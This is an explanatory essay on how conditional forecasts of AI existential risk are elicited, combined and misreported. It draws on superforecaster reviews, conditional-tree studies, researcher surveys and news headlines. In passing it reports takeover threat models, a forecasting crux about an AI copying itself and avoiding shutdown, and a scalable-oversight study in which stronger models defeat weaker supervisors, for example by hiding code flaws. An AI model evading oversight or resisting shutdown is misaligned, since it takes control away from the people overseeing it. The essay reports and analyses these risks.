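An author who has tested a chain of premises can learn more by asking other people to estimate the probability of each one. In September 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment had 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts, review Carlsmith's argument and estimate the probability of each of his six premises. Open Philanthropy agreed to pay $231,000 for the project, which also included forecasts of when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to end or permanently limit humanity's potential.

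### Good Judgment's review

The forecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another's answers, and more superforecasters joined in. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023. These are the medians from the first and last rounds:

| Premise, by 2070, given the earlier ones | September 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
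| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking systems do over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% |
| 5. AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
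| Product of the six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median of the forecasters' overall estimates | 0.3% | 1% |

The last two rows moved in opposite directions. The product of the medians was three times the group's overall estimate in 2022 and a fifth of it in May 2023.

The forecasters also answered separate questions about AGI. They gave a 40% chance that it will exist by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that losing control of it will lead to extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. The final round therefore gives four figures that someone could quote as the superforecasters' view:

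| Figure | Where it comes from | Premise | Deadline for the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Product of the six medians | None | 2070 |
| 1% | Median overall estimate for the chain | None | 2070 |
| 2.4% | 40% × 6% | None, but it counts only AGI that arrives by 2070 | 2200 |
| 6% | Median answer to the separate question | AGI by 2070 | 2200 |

### Why the four figures differ

The 0.2% and the 1% are for the same event by the same date, so differences in time window or definition can't explain the gap. Part of the explanation must be that multiplying the median answers to each premise doesn't generally give the median total. In the first round, many people gave a very low number to one premise, but they differed on which one. One forecaster gave 0.001% to the fourth premise and 100% to the second and third, while another gave 1% to the fifth and 99% to the second. Both of their totals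 were tiny, but the medians for each premise didn't reflect this because most people's answers to any single premise were higher. The final round went the other way, perhaps because people who gave a low number to one premise gave high numbers to the rest, or because their totals weren't the products of their own answers.

The sixth premise may also contribute to the gap. Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics, and the first answers to it ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Replacing the group's 40% with his 95% would raise the product to 0.5% and shrink the gap from a factor of five to a factor of two. This substitution would be appropriate if forecasters counted disempowerment as a catastrophe when they gave a total, but not when they considered the sixth premise alone.

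The difference between 1% and 2.4% could be entirely due to the time window. In the follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction, given AGI by 2070, tripled when the deadline for extinction moved from 2100 to 2200. If the same ratio holds here, the 6% estimate would fall to 2% by 2100, and 40% of that is 0.8%.

The difference in definitions, by contrast, should make the 1% larger, because a catastrophe from an APS system that falls short of AGI counts towards the 1% but not the 2.4%. An APS system has to beat the best humans at only some important tasks, which is partly why the group could give 80% for APS systems by 2070 and 40% for AGI. Carlsmith accepts that these two numbers are compatible but isn't sure that the definitions justify such a large gap. The definitions matter more when we compare conditional estimates.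 Dividing 1% by 80% gives a risk of about 1.3% if APS systems become feasible, compared with 6% if AGI exists, but the 6% assumes more capable systems and allows 130 more years for the catastrophe.

### Did the chain lower their estimates?

Good Judgment added a question about the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters had to say whether the product of their answers was much higher or lower than the probability they would have given directly to a catastrophe in which all six premises hold.

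For 17 of the 21 forecasters, we can compare the overall estimate from the first round with the product of the same person's six answers from that round. The two are about the same for 13 people, who had probably just multiplied their answers. Three gave an overall estimate higher than their product, and one gave a lower estimate.

The two largest differences may not show that multiplying produced figures the forecasters didn't believe. One person's answers multiply to 0.007%, but the stated total was 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but the stated total was 15%. Each total is identical to that person's answer to the fifth premise, so both forecasters may have repeated a conditional estimate by mistake. A third forecaster, whose answers multiply to 0.0002%, gave a total of either 20% or about zero, and had also given 20% for the sixth premise. To test for the fallacy properly, Good Judgment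 would have needed to ask for the total before anyone saw the premises.

### What Carlsmith made of the result

The chain does show where the forecasters and Carlsmith disagree. The forecasters' final medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, but their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought the dangerous situation he describes was more likely to arise, but far less likely to lead to catastrophe if it did.

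Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little, because the written reviews hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people putting the risk lower than he does. But he recognised that he couldn't ignore the result. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him less worried, because his earlier estimate should already have been an average over what he might learn. The size of the change depends on how surprising the result is, and he thinks he would have expected low numbers.

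### Choosing informative premises

Carlsmith chose premises that break up his argument, but other premises may be better for finding out what would change people's minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute searched for such premises between May 2022 and October 2023. The institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They then looked for an event, often with a deadline of 2030, that was at least 10% likely and would raise their estimate a lot. Assuming that event had happened, they looked for a second event with a later deadline, and then a third. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events, with branches for whether each one happens and an estimate of the risk at the end of every path.

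The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions, then narrowed them down using forecasts that took about a minute each. Eight superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, while 11 experts each answered a few. For every question, people estimated the probability of the premise and the risk of extinction if it came true.

The researchers scored each question by how far its answer would move a person's estimate, on average. With A for the premise and C for the catastrophe, the formula is:

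value = P(A) × D(P(C | A), P(C)) + P(not A) × D(P(C | not A), P(C))

where D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the distance between a new forecast, p, and the old one, q. It is zero if the forecast doesn't change. The formula weights the distance for each of the two answers by how likely the forecaster thinks that answer is, so even a very alarming event scores low if nobody expects it to happen.

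People who start near zero can't gain much information on this scale, so McCaslin and colleagues divide the value by the most that the person could possibly learn, which is the value of finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen:

maximum = −q × log(q) − (1 − q) × log(1 − q), with q = P(C)

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a companion study, give two illustrations of a fairly informative premise. The scores in the last row follow from the formula:

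| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 25% | 1% |
| Probability of the premise | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if the premise is true | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Risk if it is false | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

For the concerned person, using natural logarithms, the distances are 0.123 if the premise is true and 0.0057 if it is false. The question's value is 0.20 × 0.123 + 0.80 × 0.0057 = 0.029, which is 5.2% of the maximum of 0.562. Although learning that the premise is true would cut this person's estimate by three-quarters, the question is worth only about a twentieth of a definite answer, mainly because the premise is probably false.

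### What the conditional trees showed

The superforecasters' best question was whether AI would cause more than a million unintended deaths by 2050 and experts would then judge that the world's response hadn't noticeably reduced the danger. It scored 6.3% of the maximum. They gave this outcome a 6% chance, but if it happened, their estimate of the chance of extinction would be 23 times higher on average.

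McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. A well-known bet about whether a computer will pass a strict Turing test by the end of 2029 scored 0.27%, so its answer would hardly change how likely these forecasters think extinction is.

The rankings are less reliable than the general comparison. The highest-scoring question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be keeping many people from voting, travelling, using the internet or reaching their money. Its average score was 3.6%, but one person's estimates gave it 25%, because they thought the event had a 0.5% chance and would raise the risk from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven people's scores averaged about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.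 The quick filtering round also predicted the experts' opinions poorly, since a question picked at random from the bottom half of the list came second among their 2030 questions.

The two groups sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same premise. If they learned that no AGI meeting certain safety tests would exist by 2070, the experts would on average raise their estimate by half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the premise as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

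The researchers also had seven superforecasters estimate the probability of all sixteen combinations of answers to four top questions, and the risk in each. Their estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times its current level if every warning sign appeared, and 0.3 times if none did. Asking about combinations matters because warning signs tend to occur together, and someone who has already updated on one may have little to learn from the next.

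The average risk in this exercise was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey some months earlier. Two people had raised their estimates about fourfold, which explains most of the increase. The rest may be because the researchers averaged the probability of each combination separately from the risk in it.

### Sceptics and the concerned

A participant in the 2022 tournament complained that their group had hardly argued. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and one subject, AI. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

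The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates, three said the reason was the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

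The two groups also largely agreed that the technology would arrive. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. Dividing each group's median risk estimate by these figures puts the risk given such AI at about 0.13% for sceptics and 23% for the concerned. This calculation is safe enough because both figures are so close to 100%. Almost all of their disagreement is about what happens after such AI arrives. The concerned expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

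The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates, preferably ones that could be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said they would take a demonstration much more seriously than a theoretical argument. Concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. For the typical pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

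Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question that would bring them together, because if one existed they would already disagree less. That is true only if they agree on how likely each answer is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people both put the risk at 30% if a premise is true and 1% if it is false. One thinks the premise is 80% likely and the other 5%, so their overall estimates are 24.2% and 2.5%. Once they learn whether the premise is true, they will agree completely. The search for cruxes could have found a question like this. That it didn't suggests that the groups disagree less about what will happen by 2030 than about how dangerous the world would be afterward.

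### Why conditional forecasts are hard to score

Most of the questions in the study of sceptics resolve in 2030. A partial score before then would be misleading, because a question such as "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve as "yes" at any time, but usually as "no" only at the deadline. The questions resolved by 2026 would mostly be about events that had happened, so scoring only those would give too much credit to the forecasters who predicted the most change.

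Even in 2030, forecasters will be able to use the answers to score only the probabilities people gave to the premises. A forecast of the risk *given* a premise cannot be scored if the premise turns out false, and people often choose premises because they would be surprising. Few of the premises that do come true will lead to a catastrophe.

As an invented example, suppose researchers collect 100 conditional forecasts about disasters small enough that people would survive to score the forecasts. Each condition has a 10% chance of being met, so about ten are. If the risk of disaster when a condition is met is really 5%, there is about a 60% chance that no disaster follows any of the ten. If the risk is really 1%, that chance is about 90%. Seeing no disasters would therefore do little to show which figure was right.

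Extinction also undermines the incentive to be honest. Forecasting competitions often use a logarithmic score, which gives log(q) if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it doesn't, where q is the stated forecast. Someone who believes the probability is p expects to score:

p × log(q) + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

A forecaster's expected score is highest when the probability they report matches the one they believe. But if the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to award the score for predicting it. Forecasters can only be rewarded if humanity survives, and that reward is highest for those who reported a probability of zero. A forecaster who cares only about the prize should therefore say that extinction is impossible, whatever they believe.

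Reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used, avoids this by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. But it can't show whether the whole group is wrong. According to *About FRI*, the Forecasting Research Institute is developing other ways to encourage truthful long-run forecasts.

McCaslin and colleagues propose a different test for 2030, checking whether people change their estimates as they said they would. If a forecaster said that a premise would raise the risk from 0.1% to 10%, but still says 0.1% after it happens, the conditional estimate didn't describe their beliefs well. This is one of the few checks on a conditional estimate that don't require a catastrophe, though passing it wouldn't show that 10% was correct. In August 2024 the institute opened its main question and four of the warning signs to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that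 runs until 2100, so more people can now record conditional forecasts.

### Wording the questions

The premise should be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether it has come true. "AI takes away people's rights" is too vague. McCaslin and colleagues ask a more precise question about voting and travel, which would be answered yes if, among other things, AI systems keep at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. When no measurement is available, the question can specify who will judge, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it made the arrival of AGI depend on whether most of its panel agreed that it had arrived.

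Precise wording can still be unclear. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced its study of sceptics, a reader couldn't tell whether one criterion required only that copies of an AI could restart one another or something much harder, such as breaking into secure computing clusters. Two forecasters who read it differently would give different probabilities without disagreeing about AI. It helps to test the wording on a few people first and ask them to describe an event that would barely count.

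Premises joined by "or" need particular care. One of the 13 questions had a premise that would be met by a collapse in American charitable giving, a large rise in corruption in the United States or Europe, or a worldwide turn to autocracy. These events might have very different effects on the risk. Joining them with "and" narrows the premise, but often makes it too unlikely to be worth asking about.

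After that, every forecaster should answer four questions, with the same definition of catastrophe and the same final date in each:

1. What is the probability of the catastrophe by 2100?
2. What is the probability that the premise comes true by 2040?
3. Suppose you learn that it came true by 2040. What is the probability of the catastrophe by 2100?
4. Suppose you learn that it didn't. What is the probability of the catastrophe by 2100?

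Forecasters give the total first so that the premise doesn't influence it. The phrase "Suppose you learn" makes clear that they should treat the premise as news about the world, not as a policy someone imposes. The instructions should also specify that a catastrophe in 2035 that prevents the premise from coming true belongs under the fourth question.

People often skip the second or fourth question to save time. In their interviews, McCaslin and colleagues didn't ask for the probability of the premise, and later wished they had. In their survey, they asked for it, but not for the risk if the premise was false. They checked only that the total risk was larger than the probability of the premise times the risk given the premise.

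An invented forecaster shows what this check can miss. She puts the total at 5%, the premise at 40%, and the risk at 12% if the premise is true. Since 0.40 × 12% is 4.8%, she passes. But her answers leave only 0.2 percentage points for the remaining branch, which implies a risk there of about 0.3%. Asked directly, she says 3%. The law of total probability then gives:

0.40 × 12% + 0.60 × 3% = 6.6%

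The researcher should show her the 6.6% and let her decide what to change. She might accept it as her total, or keep the 5% and lower the 12% to 8%. Correcting the total for her would assume that she had thought harder about the branches than about the total, which may not be true.

Researchers should check that each forecaster's answers are consistent before calculating a median, because medians can hide inconsistent answers. They should also publish each person's answers, with names removed if necessary. Good Judgment's medians alone would not have shown that some forecasters may have given the probability of a single premise as their overall probability.

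## Reporting a conditional estimate without misleading readers

Even when forecasters' answers are consistent, whoever summarises them can still drop the premise. People who follow forecasting closely make this mistake too.

### Was takeover two thirds of the risk?

Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, published its estimates of AI risk in September 2022. Eleven members answered each question. Eli Lifland, one of the group's founders, removed the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. He also gave separate results for the five who hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining:

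| Question | All eleven | The five |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |

The newsletter Future Matters compared the 38% with the 25% and concluded that takeover made up about two thirds of the risk from AI. Lifland replied in a comment that the 38% assumes AGI and the 25% doesn't. He divided the 25% by the chance of transformative AI to get the risk of takeover given such AI, and compared that with the 38%:

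0.25 / 0.81 ≈ 0.31
0.31 / 0.38 ≈ 0.82

The editors thanked him, and the corrected issue gives takeover's share as roughly four fifths.

Lifland's correction removes the main error, but it still compares risks over different periods. His 31% is the risk of takeover by 2100, given transformative AI by 2100. The 38% is conditional on AGI by 2070 and has no deadline for the catastrophe. Transformative AI built in 2095 would count towards the 81% but have only five years to take over. A takeover in 2110 could count towards the 38% but not the 25%. Unless AI that arrives late is much more dangerous, both differences make the 31% too low for this comparison, so the true share is probably above 82%.

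The 25% isn't fully unconditional either, because it assumes that no other catastrophe comes before the first APS systems. If the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe were 95%, an invented figure, the overall risk of takeover would be just under 24%. The conditional estimate also depends on which technology is chosen as the condition. Dividing the 25% by the group's 73% for AGI, instead of its 81% for transformative AI, gives 34%, and takeover's share becomes 90%. For the five forecasters in the last column, Lifland's method gives a share of 71%.

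The forecasts support saying "most of the risk", but not giving a precise share. Samotsvety could have made this arithmetic unnecessary by also asking for the probability of takeover at any time, given AGI by 2070.

### What AI Impacts asked researchers

Lifland gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers, because he thought most of them had incoherent views on a subject they didn't see as their job. Journalists quote such surveys far more often than they quote Samotsvety. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times:

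| Edition | Researchers invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 | 10% |

(In 2024, 2,052 people replied, but some had received their invitations by mistake.)

One question in the series has the explicit premise that "HLMI will at some point exist". HLMI is high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defines as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Under that premise, respondents divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

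Aird's database lists the 5% from the first edition on its unconditional sheet, but this wording shows that it belongs on the conditional one. Moving it makes little practical difference to anyone who is nearly sure that such machines will exist one day, because the premise has no deadline.

In 2022 AI Impacts added questions that don't include the premise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives three versions, and each respondent saw one of them, chosen at random. In all three, the outcome is human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

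| Version, 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version covers only some of the catastrophes in the first, so its probability can't be higher, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so the researchers were inconsistent as a group rather than individually, perhaps because a named cause is easier to imagine, as in the study of cars that won't start.

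AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods takes the similar answers to all four questions as a sign that the result is robust, and concludes that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something like it. That is fair as a rough statement, but the four questions differ in premise, cause and deadline, so a reporter who quotes a figure has to say which question it came from. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

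The *FAQ* also answers the complaint that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The 2023 invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that committed campaigners didn't produce the result, but it doesn't show that the researchers are good forecasters, and Grace treats their answers as rough guesses.

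AI Impacts carried out the latest edition of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a median of 10% for the first version of the question, up from 5% a year earlier. A headline that researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled would be true of the median but misleading, because the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People favour round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across the three versions, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median would have been lower if two in every hundred respondents had answered below 10% instead.

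According to the article, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. The opinions also date from December 2024, so they were almost two years old when most readers first saw them.

### How the survey lost its premise

AI Impacts' own summary of the 2022 survey says that the median respondent puts the probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI will be extremely bad at 5%, but it doesn't mention that respondents were assuming human-level AI. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes the summary's sentence in a table of risk assessments, along with Ord's 1 in 10 for misaligned AI. Ord's figure is unconditional and covers a hundred years, while the surveyed researchers' figure is conditional and has no deadline. A reader who didn't know this would think that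 Ord is twice as worried as the typical researcher, but the gap might well have been wider if the researchers had answered Ord's question.

Coverage of the 2023 survey went wrong in other ways. Gizmodo reported a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. This left out disempowerment and mixed in a separate question about losing control, which had a median of 10%. IFLScience quoted the outcome in full but called the 5% median the "mean prediction". The mean was more than three times as high because a minority of researchers gave very large probabilities.

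TIME's *Katja Grace*, a short profile, kept the words "or similarly severe outcomes" after "extinction", which take up very little space. The survey's dates for human-level AI are also conditional estimates, because they assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. Most people don't notice this premise, but VentureBeat included it with the words "if science continues undisrupted". For the survey's 2024 edition, the Czech site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gave the mean, the median, the full description of the outcome, the number of answers and the response rate in three sentences.

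Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a different objection. Critics said that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. That is an argument about priorities, and someone could accept it whether the risk of extinction was 1% or 10%.

### The Compton constant

In May 2025 the Guardian reported that the physicist Max Tegmark had found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Tegmark wanted AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that we lose control of superintelligent AI. He named it after Arthur Compton, who said in 1959 that before the first atomic bomb test, physicists had put the chance of a runaway reaction at slightly less than three in a million.

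The paper behind the report is *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark wrote with Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni. It studies a plan in which a trusted AI supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. The researchers had language models of different abilities play four games, with one model supervising and the other trying to get past it. They used the results to estimate how often the plan would fail when the final system was 401 points stronger than the first supervisor on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. On that scale, a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven.

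Oversight failed about 91% of the time in a war game, 90% when the stronger model tried to hide a security flaw in computer code, 87% in Mafia (a party game about spotting liars) and 48% in debates. These conditional estimates assume that the gap in ability is about 400 points, that the supervisors use this plan and no other safeguard, that the AI tries to defeat them, and that the games resemble real supervision. To estimate the probability of losing control of the Earth from these results, we would also have to estimate how likely each premise is and whether a single failure would be enough. The paper's calculations don't include those estimates, so the 90% is Tegmark's judgement, even though it is close to two of the results.

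Tegmark's 90% is also conditional, because he has described the constant as the probability that a *race* to AGI ends in a loss of control. Anyone who uses his figure as an overall risk is treating that race as certain. To convert it to an unconditional estimate, we would need the chance of such a race and the risk from AGI built more cautiously.

The Guardian's wording suggests that the advanced AI already exists, but "pose an existential threat" is a weaker claim than "escape human control". A loaded gun on a table poses a threat even if nobody ever fires it, so a person could put the chance of a threat at 90% and the chance of a catastrophe at 5%.

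### Mistaking the overall risk for the danger once AI is built

The opposite mistake makes a technology look safer than the forecaster thinks it is. In a New York Times essay of March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that it will crash. They compared this with AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which, they wrote, half of more than 700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. (Only 162 researchers had answered the version with a median of 10%, though AI Impacts had chosen them at random.)

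In the essay's comparison, passengers are boarding a finished plane, but the question the researchers answered didn't assume that anyone would build the kind of AI that could destroy us. If an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the plane never takes off and a 10% chance overall that it crashes, the risk for anyone who flies in it is 20%. Read this way, the comparison, intended as a warning, understates the danger.

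A 10% risk of extinction leaves a 90% chance of survival, but much of that 90% may belong to futures in which AI never becomes superhuman, as one reader points out in the comments on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Someone who hears the 10% figure may wrongly conclude that we have a 90% chance of enjoying what advanced AI can do. For example, with invented numbers, AGI might arrive in 400 of 1,000 futures and destroy humanity in 100 of those. Humanity would survive in the other 900, but 600 of them would have no AGI. Only 300 futures would have both AGI and human survival, and the risk of extinction once AGI arrives would be 25%.

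Another commenter notes that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, citing their low estimates as a reason not to restrict it would be circular. Ord's estimates also factored in a response to the risks, and his total would have doubled if he had assumed that people would mostly go on ignoring them.

A survey question can also make an estimate conditional on how humans respond to the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard University that reused AI Impacts' direct question but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The paper lists the added word as a possible reason for the gap, along with the self-selected audience, the multiple-choice format and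 two years of AI progress. Because all of these changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the word.

### How people read conditional probabilities

Readers may not take in a premise even when it is printed. In 2003 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Simon Handley and David Over told people how many cards of each colour and shape were in a pack, then asked how likely it was that a statement such as "if the card is yellow, it has a circle on it" was true. About half answered with the conditional probability, the share of yellow cards that have circles. Most of the others gave the share of all cards that are both yellow and have circles.

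In the running example, someone who reads "if" in the second way would take the 10% as the chance that AGI arrives and causes catastrophe, when that chance is 6%. Careful wording of the premise won't help that reader much, because they have seen the word "if" and understood it differently. Giving both numbers should help more, because it shows the reader that they differ.

Confusion with the reverse conditional is even better documented. In 1982 David Eddy reported on doctors who were asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. The figures they had implied about 8%, but most said around 75%, which is close to the chance that a woman *with* cancer tests positive. In 1998 Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave similar problems to 48 doctors, who got 10% right when the information came as probabilities and 46% when it came as counts of patients, such as "8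 out of every 10 women with cancer". A 2017 review of such experiments by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found a smaller improvement, from about 4% correct to 24%. Counting futures out of 1,000 applies the same principle, but most readers would probably still need help to get the reverse conditional right.

Even "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" confuses people. In a study published in 2005, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what it meant. To a meteorologist, it means that some rain falls on about three in ten days with a forecast like this one. New York was the only city where most people chose that answer. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the day, followed by rain over 30% of the area. The forecasters hadn't specified what the 30% referred to, so people supplied their own interpretations.

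Susan Joslyn and colleagues found in 2009 that fewer people misread chance-of-rain forecasts when the forecasts also gave the chance of no rain. For existential risk, this suggests telling readers about the case where the premise is false as well as the premise itself.

None of these experiments used estimates of existential risk. Cards and weather are familiar and harmless, and people may read a figure that frightens them quite differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of odds and percentages tested how people give very small probabilities, not how they read them. There seems to be no published experiment on whether readers notice the premise of a conditional estimate of existential risk. Researchers could easily run one by showing half the participants "a 15% risk if AGI is built by 2070" and the other half the same sentence with the chance of AGI added, then asking everyone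 for the overall risk.

### A template

A report of an estimate should say whose it is and when they made it, then answer six questions. Samotsvety's 38% shows what to do when some answers are missing:

| Question | Samotsvety's 38% |
|---|---|
| What is the outcome? | Existential catastrophe from any AI cause |
| What is the window? | AGI by 2070; no deadline for the catastrophe |
| What is the premise? | Somebody develops AGI by 2070 |
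| How likely is the premise? | Not given for 2070; 32% within 20 years, 73% by 2100 |
| What about the remaining branch? | No estimate of the risk if AGI comes later or never |
| What human response does it assume? | Not stated |

"Not stated" is a useful answer. A reporter who guesses the missing assumption, or silently fills it in with their own, gives the forecaster a view they may not hold. In ordinary prose, the table becomes:

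"In September 2022, eleven forecasters put the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 38% if AGI is developed by 2070. They gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. They gave no estimate for the risk if AGI arrives after 2070."

When every number is available, the wording is simpler. The running example would read: "The overall risk of catastrophe is 6.4%, based on a 60% chance that AGI arrives, a 10% risk if it does and a 1% risk if it doesn't." The conditional estimate, its premise and the total should be in the same sentence, because people copy single sentences.

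The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a conditional estimate well, though for a different risk. One of its headings gives a roughly 25% chance that two more of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 "if AI progress is rapid". The text below it adds that the forecasters expect little change without that premise.

News headlines have less room for details such as an estimate's time window and source. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included "in the next 10 years" later in its headline, but CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omitted the time window. The Los Angeles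 Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) omitted both the window and the forecaster. Its summary attributed the estimate to several researchers and changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which would move the deadline from 2036 to about 2030.

The word "could" causes trouble in all three headlines. A 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone is, read literally, a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Hubinger's estimate was for extinction itself. The Los Angeles Times gives no premise for it, so it should appear as an overall risk, and a reporter could follow up by asking what he assumes governments and companies will do. A better headline would be:

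"Anthropic researcher puts risk of human extinction from AI by 2036 at more than 10%"
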